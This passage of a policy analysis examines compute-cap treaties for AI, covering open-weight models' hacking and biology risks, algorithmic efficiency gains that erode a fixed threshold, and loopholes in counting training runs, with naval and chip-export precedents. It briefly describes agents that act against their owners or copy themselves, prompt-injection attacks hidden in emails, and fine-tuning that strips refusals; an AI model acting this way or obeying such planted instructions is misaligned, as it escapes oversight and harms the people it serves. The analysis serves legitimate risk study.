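The evidence on hacking is much more recent. One of AISI's tests, "The Last Ones", simulates a company network with about 20 machines. A complete attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. AISI and CAISI tested Kimi K3 on it in July 2026, shortly before its developer, Moonshot, planned to publish the weights.

| Model | Average steps completed, out of 32 | Complete attacks |
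|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 11 | None reported |
| Kimi K3 (planned as open) | 17 | 1 of 10 |
| Best US closed models | 28.5 | 6 or 7 of 10 |

*UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) takes the single success as evidence that the model can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own, once someone gives it initial access. The simulation has no defenders, no penalty for setting off alarms and a path that its designers left open. A second test used 41 known flaws in the software that runs web programs in Google's Chrome browser. Kimi K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best closed models did so for 20 flaws on average.

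An attacker who can try repeatedly does not need a reliable model. If one attempt in ten succeeds and attempts are independent, ten attempts give a 65 per cent chance of at least one success. (One success in ten attempts is too little data to estimate the rate precisely.) Attempts are also cheap. AISI estimates that one run on the simulated network costs $46 with GLM-5.2 at advertised prices, and $85 with the Anthropic models it matches. But failed attacks on a live network leave traces, so repetition works best where nobody is monitoring the attempts, such as when searching published code for flaws.

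In October, Epoch AI tested whether GLM-5.3 could exploit real software. Firefox's developers publish the code of security fixes some time before users receive the update. Given those fixes, GLM-5.3 produced working exploits for six Firefox releases for roughly $1,000 each, and a victim would only have had to click once. This is stronger evidence of practical danger than a simulation, and an ordinary criminal could afford the cost. The test used flaws that developers had already fixed, so faster updates would remove much of the danger.

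A year earlier, OpenAI's fine-tuned model had failed in every simulated network unless given hints. The test networks differ, so the results don't give an exact rate of improvement, but they show that a finding about open models' hacking skills can go out of date within a year.

### Autonomous agents and mass persuasion

In all these tests, a model carried out an attack that a person had ordered. Some researchers worry more about an agent that acts against its owner's wishes, copies itself to other machines or improves itself. Such an agent would need several skills, including breaking into networks. Wallace and colleagues left self-improvement out of their study because gpt-oss was not close to the High level and a little extra training seemed unlikely to change that.

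Another person can also take control of an owner's agent by hiding instructions in an email or document that the agent reads. CAISI tried 31 publicly known attacks of this kind on GLM-5.2, and none succeeded. When CAISI used software to search for new attacks, GLM-5.2 resisted them for longer than other open models but not for as long as the American closed models.

Evidence on mass persuasion is thinner, since neither institute measured it in these assessments. Baker and colleagues count large AI disinformation farms among the large-scale uses that checks of public AI products would miss. But generating the disinformation does not require a large data centre. At two GPU-seconds per 1,000-token answer from Llama 3.1 405B, sixteen H100s could produce about 690,000 answers a day. Even a tenth of that would be more than most propaganda offices could write. The operator would still need convincing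 accounts and an audience, and holding long personal conversations with tens of millions of people would require far more chips.

One serious harm from small-scale use is already common. Modified open image models have become the most widely used tools for producing AI-generated child sexual abuse material, according to Bengio and colleagues. People can produce this material with little hardware and models that are years old.

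### Filtering data and hardening weights

Developers could lower these risks by publishing models that lack dangerous knowledge, most simply by removing it from the training data. OpenAI did a mild version of this for gpt-oss, filtering out hazardous biological material and using about half as much of several biology datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared it with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose developers had not cut those datasets. After both models were trained in the same way to stop refusing requests, they did about equally well in biology. The filtering therefore had no obvious safety benefit, although the result also suggests that an adversary would gain little by quickly putting the missing material back.

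Filtering the training data more thoroughly looks better. Bengio and colleagues report evidence that it resists later tampering better than other methods, and that it works better against complex abilities, such as helping to develop a weapon, than against simple ones, such as writing offensive text. But developers cannot be sure of finding every harmful document in an enormous dataset. A model with a browser can also look up some of what it never learned, and browsing accounted for much of the biology gain in OpenAI's study. In cybersecurity, filtering can make the model less useful to customers, because the programming skills they pay for are also useful for attacks.

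Other researchers try to harden a finished model by making it "unlearn" dangerous knowledge or by altering how it represents harmful concepts. These methods have held up poorly. Fine-tuning on fewer than 100 examples can reverse unlearning. If each example had 1,000 tokens, that would take about 2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP even for a model as large as Llama 3.1 405B, which is about 40,000 times less than the MIRI draft's reporting threshold. Any compute limit low enough to cover this would also cover nearly all ordinary fine-tuning.

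Hosting sites can still put a significant barrier in front of many casual offenders by removing dangerous models from their catalogues, according to *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Determined offenders can find copies elsewhere. Filtering could make future open models safer, but it doesn't affect models people have already downloaded.

### Which harms a training cap reduces

A training cap does little to prevent harms that one person can cause with an existing model. Harms that require running many copies of a model are easier to limit because the large data centre needed to run them is easier to find, but inspectors would then have to enforce rules about how models are used. A cap works best against dangers that only a new and much larger model would bring.

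| Harm | With a few chips | With many chips | Effect of a training cap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Expert advice for one group, which still has to do the laboratory work | Little extra, because a group needs few answers | None on existing models; may keep better advisers from appearing |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks on weak networks and exploits for known flaws | Attacks on many targets at once | Slows the growth of skill |
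| Autonomous agents | A few agents working for one owner | Thousands of copies, for example doing AI research | Strong if the danger needs a more capable model |
| Mass persuasion | Hundreds of thousands of messages a day | Personal conversations with millions of people | Small, because existing models already write well |
| Abusive images | Already common | Little extra | None |
| Superintelligence | No known route from existing open models | Probably a very large training run | The main purpose of the strict cap |

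The division between few and many chips is not sharp. Suppose an attacker used a model the size of Llama 3.1 405B and each attack took 100 million tokens, the limit in AISI's network test. Sixteen H100s running at 40 per cent of their full speed would need about three and a half hours per attack. That is about seven attacks a day, which could seriously damage a few hospitals or companies. A data centre with 100,000 chips could make more than 40,000 attacks a day and could threaten a whole economy.

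The remaining risk also depends on the level of the cap. Epoch AI estimates that gpt-oss-120b took 4.9 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train, Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10²⁴ and DeepSeek-V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴. All three exceed the MIRI draft's limit of 10²⁴, so that treaty would prohibit training successors at the same scale. The risk would then grow mainly through adaptation of existing models and better methods. A cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have allowed all three, and a cap of 10²⁷ would allow open models trained with a hundred times as much compute as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Under a looser treaty, small-scale use could become more dangerous every year even if everyone complied, unless the treaty also restricted what developers may publish.

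A strict cap could also give defenders more time. AISI describes the gap between closed and open models as a period in which defenders with access to the best closed models can prepare. That period would last longer if nobody could train a new open model as capable as the best closed ones, provided that the owners of those closed models kept their weights secret.

### How much of this is tolerable

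People who would accept the exemption point out that open models also help defenders. When Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, was attacked in July 2026, commercial models refused to analyse the attack files. According to *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, the company instead used a copy of GLM-5.2 on its own machines. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argues that systems which stop one attack can stop millions more.

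Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, adds that restrictions may make risky activity harder to monitor. If governments cut off access without offering a supervised alternative, users may turn to smuggled chips, unofficial copies and foreign providers. Poorer countries would be hurt most. Only 39 countries host public cloud regions, and just 30 of those offer the chips that AI needs, so a downloaded model is the only kind many governments can run and adapt themselves. Gomes also notes that researchers have removed safeguards from closed models through the fine-tuning services that companies sell. This weakens the case for singling out open models, although a company can monitor or withdraw such a service.

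Henry Papadatos of SaferAI, a non-profit that studies AI risk, considers the defensive argument overstated. He says in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that a ransomware gang can change tactics in a week, while a hospital cannot. According to the security publication Lawfare, open models have become extremely useful for several kinds of offensive hacking. Wallace and colleagues, whose study supported a release, warn against looking only at how much risk each new model adds to that of existing models, because a series of small increases could add up to a dangerous level.

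These disagreements are mostly about harms that grow with the number of attackers and attacks. Societies already tolerate some crime like this, and they can respond with better software, policing and insurance. On the evidence so far, small-scale hacking is a harm of this kind. It is becoming cheaper and more skilful, but the best open models still fail at most of the hardest tasks, and defenders can use the same tools.

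Baker and colleagues warn of a different kind of harm, one that a frontier model might cause without large-scale use. If a few hundred good answers could help one group start an epidemic, limiting the number of chips or copies would do almost nothing to prevent it, and the exemption would be hard to defend at any level of the training cap. Whether current open models can give that help depends on how much of the difficulty lies in knowledge rather than laboratory skill. The best public worst-case test dates from August 2025 and used a model that newer open ones have clearly overtaken, so the warning is strongest in biology, where a mistake would also do the most harm.

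## Why a fixed threshold loses force over time

A training cap limits computation, but AI developers keep finding ways to reach the same capability with less of it. A fixed ban at 10²⁴ FLOP would therefore permit more capable models each year, even if every party obeyed it. Published estimates of this efficiency gain range from less than twofold to sixtyfold a year, so a cap could keep much of its force for a decade or lose it within two years.

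### How developers get the same ability from less computation

A better algorithm lets a model learn more from each operation. The largest algorithmic improvement of the past decade was the switch from LSTMs, networks that read text one token after another, to transformers, which process a whole passage at once. Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, trained small versions of both. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computation as the transformer to reach one level of accuracy, and 29 times as much to reach a higher one. Most of the other changes they tested saved less than half of the computation.

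Better data has a similar effect. Developers have moved from raw web pages to filtered text and to synthetic text written by other models, aimed at the tasks they care about. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that better data accounts for much of what people call algorithmic progress. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 came out almost six years apart. If efficiency had risen tenfold a year, it would have grown about a millionfold between them, which is hard to explain by the differences between two fairly similar designs. But data may not explain everything either. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison in which most older web datasets were within a factor of three of each other.

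Distillation means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. In an early example, DistilBERT kept 97 per cent of its teacher's performance with 3 per cent of the training computation. Part of this saving appears only because the usual count leaves out the computation used to train the teacher. Epoch AI notes that distillation reduces the computation needed to reach an existing level of ability but does not make a higher level possible.

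The MIRI draft lets people keep using models made before the treaty, so plenty of teacher models would remain available. Using them to generate training examples is inference, which the draft doesn't count as training. Inspectors could still object to the practice for training runs above 10²² FLOP, because the draft's definition of training methods includes data generation. Below that threshold, small models could get closer to the capabilities of the best pre-treaty models without anyone having to report it.

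### The decay formula

Let *g* be the factor by which the computation needed for a given ability falls each year. If *g* is 3, a developer needs a third as much after one year and a ninth as much after two. After *t* years, a run of *C* FLOP matches an earlier run of:

*C* × *g*ᵗ

To find how long a cap of *C* takes to permit the ability of an earlier, larger run of *D* FLOP, solve for *t*:

*t* = log(*D*/*C*) / log *g*

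An earlier run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP used 500 times as much compute as a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP allows. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a run at the cap can match the earlier one in about 5.7 years; if it improves tenfold a year, this takes about 2.7 years. The last column of the table gives the same calculation for a run of 10²² FLOP, the largest that the MIRI draft does not require anyone to report.

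| *g* (yearly factor) | Years for 10²⁴ FLOP to match an earlier 5 × 10²⁶ | Years for 10²² FLOP to match it |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 15.3 | 26.7 |
| 2 | 9.0 | 15.6 |
| 3 | 5.7 | 9.8 |
| 6 | 3.5 | 6.0 |
| 10 | 2.7 | 4.7 |
| 60 | 1.5 | 2.6 |

A fixed threshold starts to lose force when drafters choose the number, before the treaty takes effect. MIRI expected one to two years to pass between the two. By the end of that period, a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP would permit what took 3 to 9 × 10²⁴ FLOP when the number was chosen if *g* is 3, or 10²⁵ to 10²⁶ FLOP if *g* is 10.

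A cap still slows progress a good deal. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) multiplies yearly gains of 1.5x from cheaper hardware, 2.5x from higher spending and 3x from better algorithms, and rounds the product down to tenfold yearly growth in "effective compute". Under a cap, cheaper hardware and higher spending can't make any single run larger, so only the threefold gain from algorithms remains.

### Why the estimates of *g* differ so much

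For some time the standard figure was threefold a year, from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) by Ho and colleagues, which compared 231 language models released between 2012 and 2023. According to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), the study found that the computation needed for a fixed level of performance halved every 8.4 months, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This gives a *g* of 2.7, with a range of 1.8 to 6.3. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* still gives 2 to 6, and the MIRI draft uses 3.

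Estimates based on newer models are mostly higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many test scores into one measure of ability and estimates about 6× per year. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) uses models from 2023 to 2025. For each level of ability, it draws a line through the models that reached that level with less computation than any before them. The median line gives 16× per year, and a weighted average of the lines gives 60×.

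| Source | Basis | Estimate of *g* | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ho and colleagues | 231 models, 2012–2023, pre-training only | About 3 | 1.8 to 6.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Small experiments, extrapolated to the scale of 2023 | 2.1 | Not given |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* | Combined test scores | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| Epoch AI | Judgement from the literature, all training | 10 | 2 to 50 |
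| MIRI | Judgement for the year ahead, including post-training | 20 | 2 to 200 |

The estimates differ partly because they count different things. Ho and colleagues left out post-training, which has since improved a great deal. Gundlach and colleagues cite one estimate that equates the arrival of reasoning models with a tenfold gain in pre-training computation. MIRI's figure describes how much less computation a developer needs to reproduce an ability that somebody already has. Distillation helps with that, so 16 or 60 is a better guide to how quickly small developers would approach the best pre-treaty models than to how quickly anyone would surpass them.

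The methods are also weak. Developers publish few figures for training computation, so each trend line is based on only a handful of models. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the computation. A line through those two models implies that efficiency grows by a factor of more than 200 million a year. The statistical models avoid such implausible results but assume that every laboratory has equally good methods at any given date. The researcher Parker Whitfill has argued that this assumption could make the growth rate from Ho and colleagues up to nine times too high. Developers also tune their models to public tests, which exaggerates progress.

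Peter Barnett, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, uses a range of 3 to 60 in *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). For recent models, 3 is near the bottom of the central estimates. A negotiator who relies on 3 assumes that the cap will lose force slowly.

### Whether small runs benefit as much as large ones

The formula applies the same *g* to runs of every size, which may be wrong. Ho and colleagues' estimate implies a total gain of about 22,000 times between 2012 and 2023. When Gundlach and colleagues trained models with around 10¹⁵ FLOP, they could account for a gain of less than 100 times, even after adding other researchers' estimates for improvements they had not tested. Spread over eleven years, that is about 1.5 times a year.

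Their explanation is that the best innovations save more compute in larger runs. The same improvements add up to a 3,360-fold saving when extrapolated to 1.3 × 10²² FLOP, which they take as the scale of notable models in 2023. Much of the apparent progress in algorithms would then have come from using one or two good ideas in ever larger runs. A cap that stops runs from growing would also stop that source of progress.

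Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* concludes that a hard cap would last longer than the MIRI draft assumes. Using figures from an earlier version of the study, it estimates that efficiency doubled every 7 months between 2017 and 2025 as runs grew, but would have doubled only every 13 months if runs had stayed at 10¹⁸ FLOP. That is a *g* of about 1.9, most of it from the switch to transformers.

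The argument is a good one, but the experiments behind it are tiny by the standards of these treaties. A run of 10²² FLOP, which the MIRI draft leaves unmonitored, is ten million times larger than one of 10¹⁵, and Gundlach and colleagues calculate a gain of thousands of times at about that larger size. Today's best methods therefore already work well at scales the draft leaves unmonitored, and the only doubt is whether methods not yet discovered will too.

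Other evidence points to real gains in modest runs. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that algorithmic progress cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a small model by current standards, by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026, or about 2.5 times a year. Epoch AI adds that the study by Gundlach and colleagues extrapolates across five powers of ten and hardly covers data or post-training. It also notes that models recently improved for a year without much growth in training computation, which is easier to explain by better data than by scale.

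### Smaller clusters and cheaper chips

If the computation needed to train a dangerous model falls by two-thirds each year, the cluster needed to train it in a given time shrinks at the same rate. Scher and Thiergart give the example of a model that needed 10,000 H100s in 2022 and about 1,000 two years later. To keep the same assurance, inspectors would have to lower the minimum size of cluster they monitor by the same factor, *g*, every year.

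The MIRI draft sets the threshold at 16 H100-equivalents. If training efficiency improves threefold a year, a single H100 could do after two and a half years what 16 could do at the start. If it improves tenfold a year, this would take 14 months. A gaming card has about a third of an H100's computing power, so one card could match the original 16 H100s after three and a half years at the slower rate or 20 months at the faster one. Its small memory would make training large models harder, which might add some time. Scher and colleagues doubt that anyone could monitor consumer computers, and think it would be wrong to try.

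A looser treaty has more room at first but soon loses the help of satellites. With a ban at 10²⁷ FLOP, inspectors would at first need to find only clusters of 16,000 H100s or more, which satellites detect fairly dependably. A year later they would need to find clusters of 5,300 if the required size had fallen threefold, or 1,600 if it had fallen tenfold. Control over chip factories weakens too. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that simpler secret factories would eventually be good enough.

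Separately, cheaper chips reduce the price of a training run, though they don't change how many H100-equivalents it needs. Scher and Thiergart cite an improvement of 1.3 times a year in computation per dollar, and *From AGI to ASI* gives 1.5. Combined with *g*, these rates make the cost of a given ability fall each year by a factor of about 4 if *g* is 3, and 13 to 15 if *g* is 10. After three years, a model that costs a million dollars to train today would cost $11,000 to $17,000 in the first case and a few hundred dollars in the second.

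The world's stock of chips would also keep growing during a treaty, which would shorten the time needed for a breakout. Gan (2026), in *Agreements Have a Clock*, models two rivals that pause development while their computing capacity doubles every six months. At the start of the pause, a follower six months behind would need 12 months of secret work to catch the leader. After two years, it would need less than 6 months. With less time to respond, each side has to spend more on monitoring to deter the other. In Gan's example, the pause stops being worth the cost after 19 months, or after almost 32 months if monitoring costs half as much. The inputs are illustrative, so these dates are not forecasts, but chip growth would weaken the pause even if algorithms did not improve. For this reason, the MIRI draft allows its Executive Council to limit yearly chip production.

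### Lowering the threshold

One remedy is to lower the limit as methods improve. Article III of the MIRI draft allows the head of the inspectorate to immediately change the FLOP thresholds, the cluster size that requires monitoring and the boundaries of restricted research if waiting would create a security risk. The change lapses after 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it.

The inspectorate would first have to notice that methods had improved. It would see the code and results of declared runs, and the draft provides for tests of the resulting models. It could detect steady progress this way but might miss a sudden advance like the transformer, which Scher and colleagues estimate was alone worth about two years of ordinary progress.

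Inside declared facilities, inspectors could check a lower limit the same way they check the current one. Elsewhere, lowering the FLOP limit achieves little unless the chip limit falls too. If training efficiency triples each year, the FLOP limit would have to drop from 10²⁴ to 10²² in a little over four years to keep up. If efficiency grows tenfold each year, it would have to drop that far in two. A training run on the 16 exempt chips could reach the new limit in about a week. For such a run to take two years again, the exemption would have to shrink to a sixth of an H100, or half a gaming card.

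Each reduction would also cover groups that the previous limit had exempted, such as university laboratories and eventually hobbyists. A more basic objection is likely in the Executive Council, where a government that believes it is ahead under the current rules can let the 30 days run out and use its veto. Negotiators on AI would also have to lower their limit as monitoring got harder, whereas Congress's Office of Technology Assessment wanted to lower the limit on nuclear tests as monitoring improved.

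### A list of approved techniques

The MIRI draft also aims to slow the research that weakens the threshold. Inspectors would check a run's methods against a list of approved techniques before allowing it to exceed 10²² FLOP. The draft defines methods broadly, to include a model's architecture, how its developer selects or generates data, and the training algorithm. MIRI expects the list to contain methods that existed before the treaty, so an unfamiliar one would be a sign of illegal research.

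This is probably the easiest remedy to verify, because the developer has to hand over the evidence before starting. But the inspectors would see a company's most valuable secrets, and Scher and colleagues acknowledge that verification might leak sensitive information. A list also deals badly with gradual improvement in data. A developer can use an approved filtering method and still get a better model from a better collection of text, and an inspector may struggle to decide when that amounts to a new technique.

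Nobody would check the list below 10²² FLOP. The list also leaves out methods that don't change a model's weights, such as better prompts.

### Restrictions on research

To cover what the list misses, Article VIII restricts research that would make general-purpose models much more capable or much cheaper to train, as well as research on training methods that avoid monitored facilities and on better AI chips. The inspectorate would sort this work into controlled research, which governments would monitor, and banned research, which nobody could fund, teach or publish. Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, could continue.

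To check compliance, American and Chinese officials would interview researchers who had worked on restricted topics and keep track of where they were employed. Some organisations would have auditors from both countries on site, and whistleblowers could claim asylum. Scher and colleagues think this is feasible because the field is small. They counted 2,708 named contributors to models from six developers and estimate that the leading companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical.

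They concede that a research ban is "controversial and normally a bad idea". The American government has restricted nuclear information since 1946, but scientists developed that field largely under state control. AI methods, by contrast, are in public papers, and about 70,000 people attend the main conferences. A few people with ordinary computers could also pursue a different approach to AI without attracting attention. Barnett adds that researchers might move to countries that refuse to cooperate, and that governments might not let foreign inspectors into classified programmes. An honest government could not then prove that it had no secret project.

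Forethought thinks the ban is less necessary than MIRI believes if most good ideas only help in larger runs, since a hard cap would already prevent those runs. It also thinks a ban would be ineffective under plans such as AI 2040, which would let runs grow from 10²⁶ to 10³² FLOP by 2035 while trying to hold algorithms back. At that scale, even a clumsy version of a good idea would stand out. Barnett thinks any pause longer than a few months needs some restriction. If *g* is 10 or more, he is right about a low cap. If *g* is below 2, a treaty could probably do without the most intrusive part of the MIRI draft for several years.

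### Whether a cap slows research, and what AI researchers would change

A cap may itself reduce *g*. In Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities*, a University of Chicago team reviewed past advances and found that the largest took a great deal of computation to develop and validate. An idea that will matter at 10²⁶ FLOP may look useless at 10²⁰, and many that look good in small tests fail in large ones. Researchers under a cap could test ideas only at the sizes it allows, where others have already searched for years. Gundlach and colleagues also expect that limits on computation, including legal ones, could slow algorithmic progress substantially.

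This benefit depends on a low cap. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would force developers to stop experimenting at the scale of their current models, while a cap of 10²⁷ would let them repeat any experiment known in 2025. Even a low cap would do less to slow work on data and post-training, where it is unclear how much large runs matter.

AI systems that do research could overwhelm this effect. Cunningham and colleagues define a self-sustaining acceleration as one in which AI keeps speeding up its own progress without more human researchers or more training computation. That is close to the situation under a cap. They calculate that it would begin if each one-point rise on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index made AI research at least 15 per cent more productive. In September 2026 they estimated that the actual figure had been around 9 per cent since companies launched coding agents, and they found signs that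 it was rising. The calculation is rough and relies on engineers' reports of their own productivity. They do not rule out the figure reaching 15 per cent in the near future.

If large experiments are indispensable, automated researchers would run into the same limit as human ones. Epoch AI considers that a real obstacle, but still gives about a 15 per cent chance that automated research would improve efficiency 100,000-fold in a year. A capability that took 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train would then take 5 × 10²¹. Sixteen H100s could complete that training run in four days, and it would fall below the level at which the MIRI draft starts monitoring.

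Most of the checks on researchers would also stop working if AI automated the research, since inspectors can interview a few thousand people but not the copies of a model. Inspectors would have to monitor inference instead, which is one reason Scher and colleagues want a treaty in force before AI can automate much of this work. If a model with that ability already existed when the treaty began, the permission to keep using old models would cover it, and nobody would check what it was working on if it ran on 16 chips or fewer.

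## Whether the exemption invites evasion below the line

A government or company that wants more than a training cap allows can lawfully build right up to the limit. It can exploit unclear counting rules so that a project larger than the negotiators intended still appears to comply. Or it can secretly break the rules and pass the work off as permitted small-scale activity. Detection and penalties deter only secret violations. Negotiators can address lawful building only by changing the limit, and they can stop the exploitation of unclear counting rules only by writing better ones.

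### Cruisers of 10,000 tons

The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 restricted the construction of battleships, battle cruisers and aircraft carriers by the United States, Britain, Japan, France and Italy. It did not limit the number of ordinary cruisers, which were smaller warships, but it capped each one's displacement at 10,000 tons, according to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *Washington Naval Treaty*.

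A new race to build cruisers soon began. American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament* describes admirals rushing to build ships just under the 10,000-ton limit. A 1925 report in Papers Past, New Zealand's online newspaper archive, said that naval experts in all the leading powers were trying to get the greatest possible speed and striking power out of that tonnage. Papers Past's *New Cruisers* records a complaint by Earl Jellicoe, who had commanded Britain's main fleet in the First World War, that the limit had immediately made nearly every British cruiser obsolete and forced a 10,000-ton standard on all future ones.

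The expense pushed governments back into talks. A conference at Geneva failed in 1927, but the London Naval Treaty of 1930 divided cruisers into heavy and light and capped each country's total tonnage (Ramold (2022), *London Naval Treaty*). The United States had planned 23 heavy cruisers but agreed to complete no more than 15 before 1936, with an option to have three more under construction, and Britain dropped three (Papers Past, *Treaty Results*). Another treaty in 1936 lowered the limit for cruisers to 8,000 tons but let countries depart from the restrictions if a non-signatory built ships that exceeded them (Naval Gazing (2019)).

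Negotiators therefore took eight years to close the gap. The naval history blog Naval Gazing (2018) still judges the Washington treaty a success for everyone involved, despite extensive Japanese cheating, because it stopped an emerging arms race and cut spending on warships. Britain and the United States gained a political justification for smaller navies, and Japan could keep far more tonnage than its economy would have supported in an open race.

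A training cap has the same structure if it limits the size of each run but not the number of runs. Developers could train many models just below 10²⁴ FLOP and would try to get as much as possible from each. Building in numbers would help them less than it helps with cruisers, which can fight together, because ten separate models of 10²⁴ FLOP do not add up to one of 10²⁵ unless developers find a good way to combine them.

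### Chips designed to pass the export test

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports to China of chips that exceeded limits on both performance and the speed of exchanging data with other chips. Nvidia responded with the A800, which AI Business' *Nvidia Offers Slower AI Chip to China Amid US Export Ban* describes as essentially the restricted A100 with slower connections. Nvidia later added the H800, a similar version of the H100, and could legally sell both in China.

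Nvidia kept its Chinese customers, and US officials came to believe that the chips it sold them were nearly as capable of training AI models as the restricted ones, according to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. DeepSeek used one such chip, the H800, to train V3, which MIRI later used as a reference point for its ban.

In October 2023 the government dropped connection speed, which Nvidia had designed around, from its test and added performance density, which is a chip's performance divided by its area. On the rule's performance scale, an H100 scores 15,840 and the existing limit was 4,800. A buyer could have matched a chip at that limit by combining three that scored 1,600 each, so the new rule restricts data-centre chips that score 1,600 or more if their density is at least 5.92. Rhodium Group's *All In* (2023) notes that this density threshold is just below the A100's 6.04.

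Exporters must also notify the government before they sell certain chips that fall just below the new limits, so officials can see what companies design next. Rhodium Group points out that chipmakers must now consider the risk that the government will see how the industry adapts and move the limits again. This makes designing chips right up to the line less attractive. The rule was due to take effect on 17 November, but on 23 October the government told Nvidia that the restrictions on several chips, including the A800 and H800, applied at once, according to Export Compliance Daily's *Nvidia Informed New Chip Export Controls 'Effective Immediately'* (2023). Nvidia therefore had little time to rush out deliveries, unlike the nuclear powers, which had almost two years to conduct large tests before the 150-kiloton limit applied.

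The United States could close the gap within about a year because it needed nobody's consent, whereas treaty parties would have to agree on each change. The MIRI draft does have an equivalent of the notification zone, since it requires developers to report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ FLOP.

### What counts as one training run

Even a limit on tonnage has to specify what counts toward a ship's weight. Under the 1930 treaty, reproduced in NavWeaps' *International Treaty for the Limitation and Reduction of Naval Armament*, a submarine's tonnage was its weight when fully manned and equipped but without fuel, lubricating oil, fresh water or ballast water. Training computation is more open to dispute, because developers build models in stages, often from parts that other people trained.

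The MIRI draft's limit of 10²³ FLOP applies to a "post-training run", and its definitions leave unclear whether successive runs on the same model count as one. Suppose a developer trains an old model twelve times in a row, using 9 × 10²¹ FLOP each time. Each run is too small to require reporting, but together they use 1.08 × 10²³ FLOP, which is over the limit.

The obvious remedy is to count training compute cumulatively. The European Union's AI Act applies its threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP to the total computation used to train a model. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat any further development by the original developer after the start of the main pre-training run as part of the same model, so later training adds to the total.

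A treaty cannot copy this unchanged for models that already exist. Llama 3.1 405B took 38 times the training compute the MIRI ban allows, so a cap on lifetime compute would forbid even the smallest change to it. Negotiators could instead count every existing model's compute from zero on the day the treaty takes effect and let all later training share one allowance of 10²³ FLOP. That would hardly affect ordinary users, because the allowance would cover 5,000 fine-tuning jobs of the size in the first section's table.

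The EU also had to decide who is responsible when somebody else changes a model. Under the Commission's guidelines, a modifier becomes the provider of the modified model, and takes on a provider's legal duties, if the modification uses more than a third as much computation as the original model's training. The Commission chose a fraction because the same adaptation takes more computation on a larger model. A modifier who can neither find out nor estimate the original model's training computation uses a third of 10²⁵ FLOP for models in the systemic-risk class and a third of 10²³ FLOP for others. In its *General FAQ*, the European Commission says it expects most fine-tuning to stay below the threshold and notes that the guidelines are not legally binding.

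For Llama 3.1 405B, one third is about 1.3 × 10²⁵ FLOP, more than a hundred times MIRI's fixed limit. The EU can be this permissive because its rule determines who must document and assess a model, and forbids nothing. The fraction would work badly as a treaty limit because it would allow the most additional training for the largest models. Four companies could also each add 30 per cent of the original computation in turn without crossing the line, although the Commission treats the fraction as indicative and can judge individual cases.

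Developers sometimes merge models by averaging their weights, which takes almost no computation. Under its guidelines, the Commission adds up the computation behind all the parts. The guidelines don't specify whether shared training counts once or twice, so merging two adapted versions of a model that share a pre-training run of 6 × 10²³ FLOP could produce a total of 1.2 × 10²⁴, although nobody trained anything that large. The MIRI draft defines a training run as a process that optimises a model's parameters by search or learning, and it is unclear whether simple averaging qualifies.

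Synthetic data produces the largest discrepancy. Suppose a developer uses Llama 3.1 405B to generate a trillion tokens, keeps the best tenth and trains a 7-billion-parameter model on it. The training takes about 4 × 10²¹ FLOP, too little to require reporting under the MIRI draft. Generating the text takes 8 × 10²³ FLOP, nearly 200 times as much. The Commission counts all of that, including the discarded nine-tenths, unless the data is publicly accessible. The exception exists because public synthetic text may be indistinguishable from other public text, but it would let a developer remove the computation from the total by publishing the data. Sixteen H100s would need about four years to generate a trillion tokens, so a developer who wanted the text sooner would have to use a declared data centre, where inspectors could at least see the activity.

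| Case | MIRI draft | EU guidelines |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated training of one model | Unclear whether runs add up | The original developer's runs add up; others become providers above one third |
| Merged models | Unclear | Computation behind all the parts counts |
| Private synthetic data | Does not count as training | Counts, including discarded text |
| Public synthetic data | Does not count as training | Does not count |
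| Training of a teacher model used in distillation | Does not count | Does not count |
| Operations with fewer bits | Higher of the actual number and the 16-bit equivalent | All operations count equally |

The Commission also accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent. With that margin, a developer who reports 9 × 10²³ FLOP may have used 1.17 × 10²⁴, which would break the MIRI ban. A treaty would need a narrower margin, or a rule for honest errors, to avoid accusations like those over Soviet test yields.

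Better definitions remove the excuse for oversized projects but don't help inspectors find them. Under the MIRI draft, nobody reports runs below 10²² FLOP, so inspectors cannot add them up. A cumulative rule would make the twelve small runs a breach instead of a loophole, but inspectors would still have to discover it.

### Training spread over many small sites

Splitting a run among several sites brings no legal advantage under the MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues, because chips that work on a task together count as one group wherever they are. The draft would also bar owners from networking small groups into a larger one, rotating chips among sites to defeat monitoring, or breaking up a large cluster so that its parts fall below the limit.

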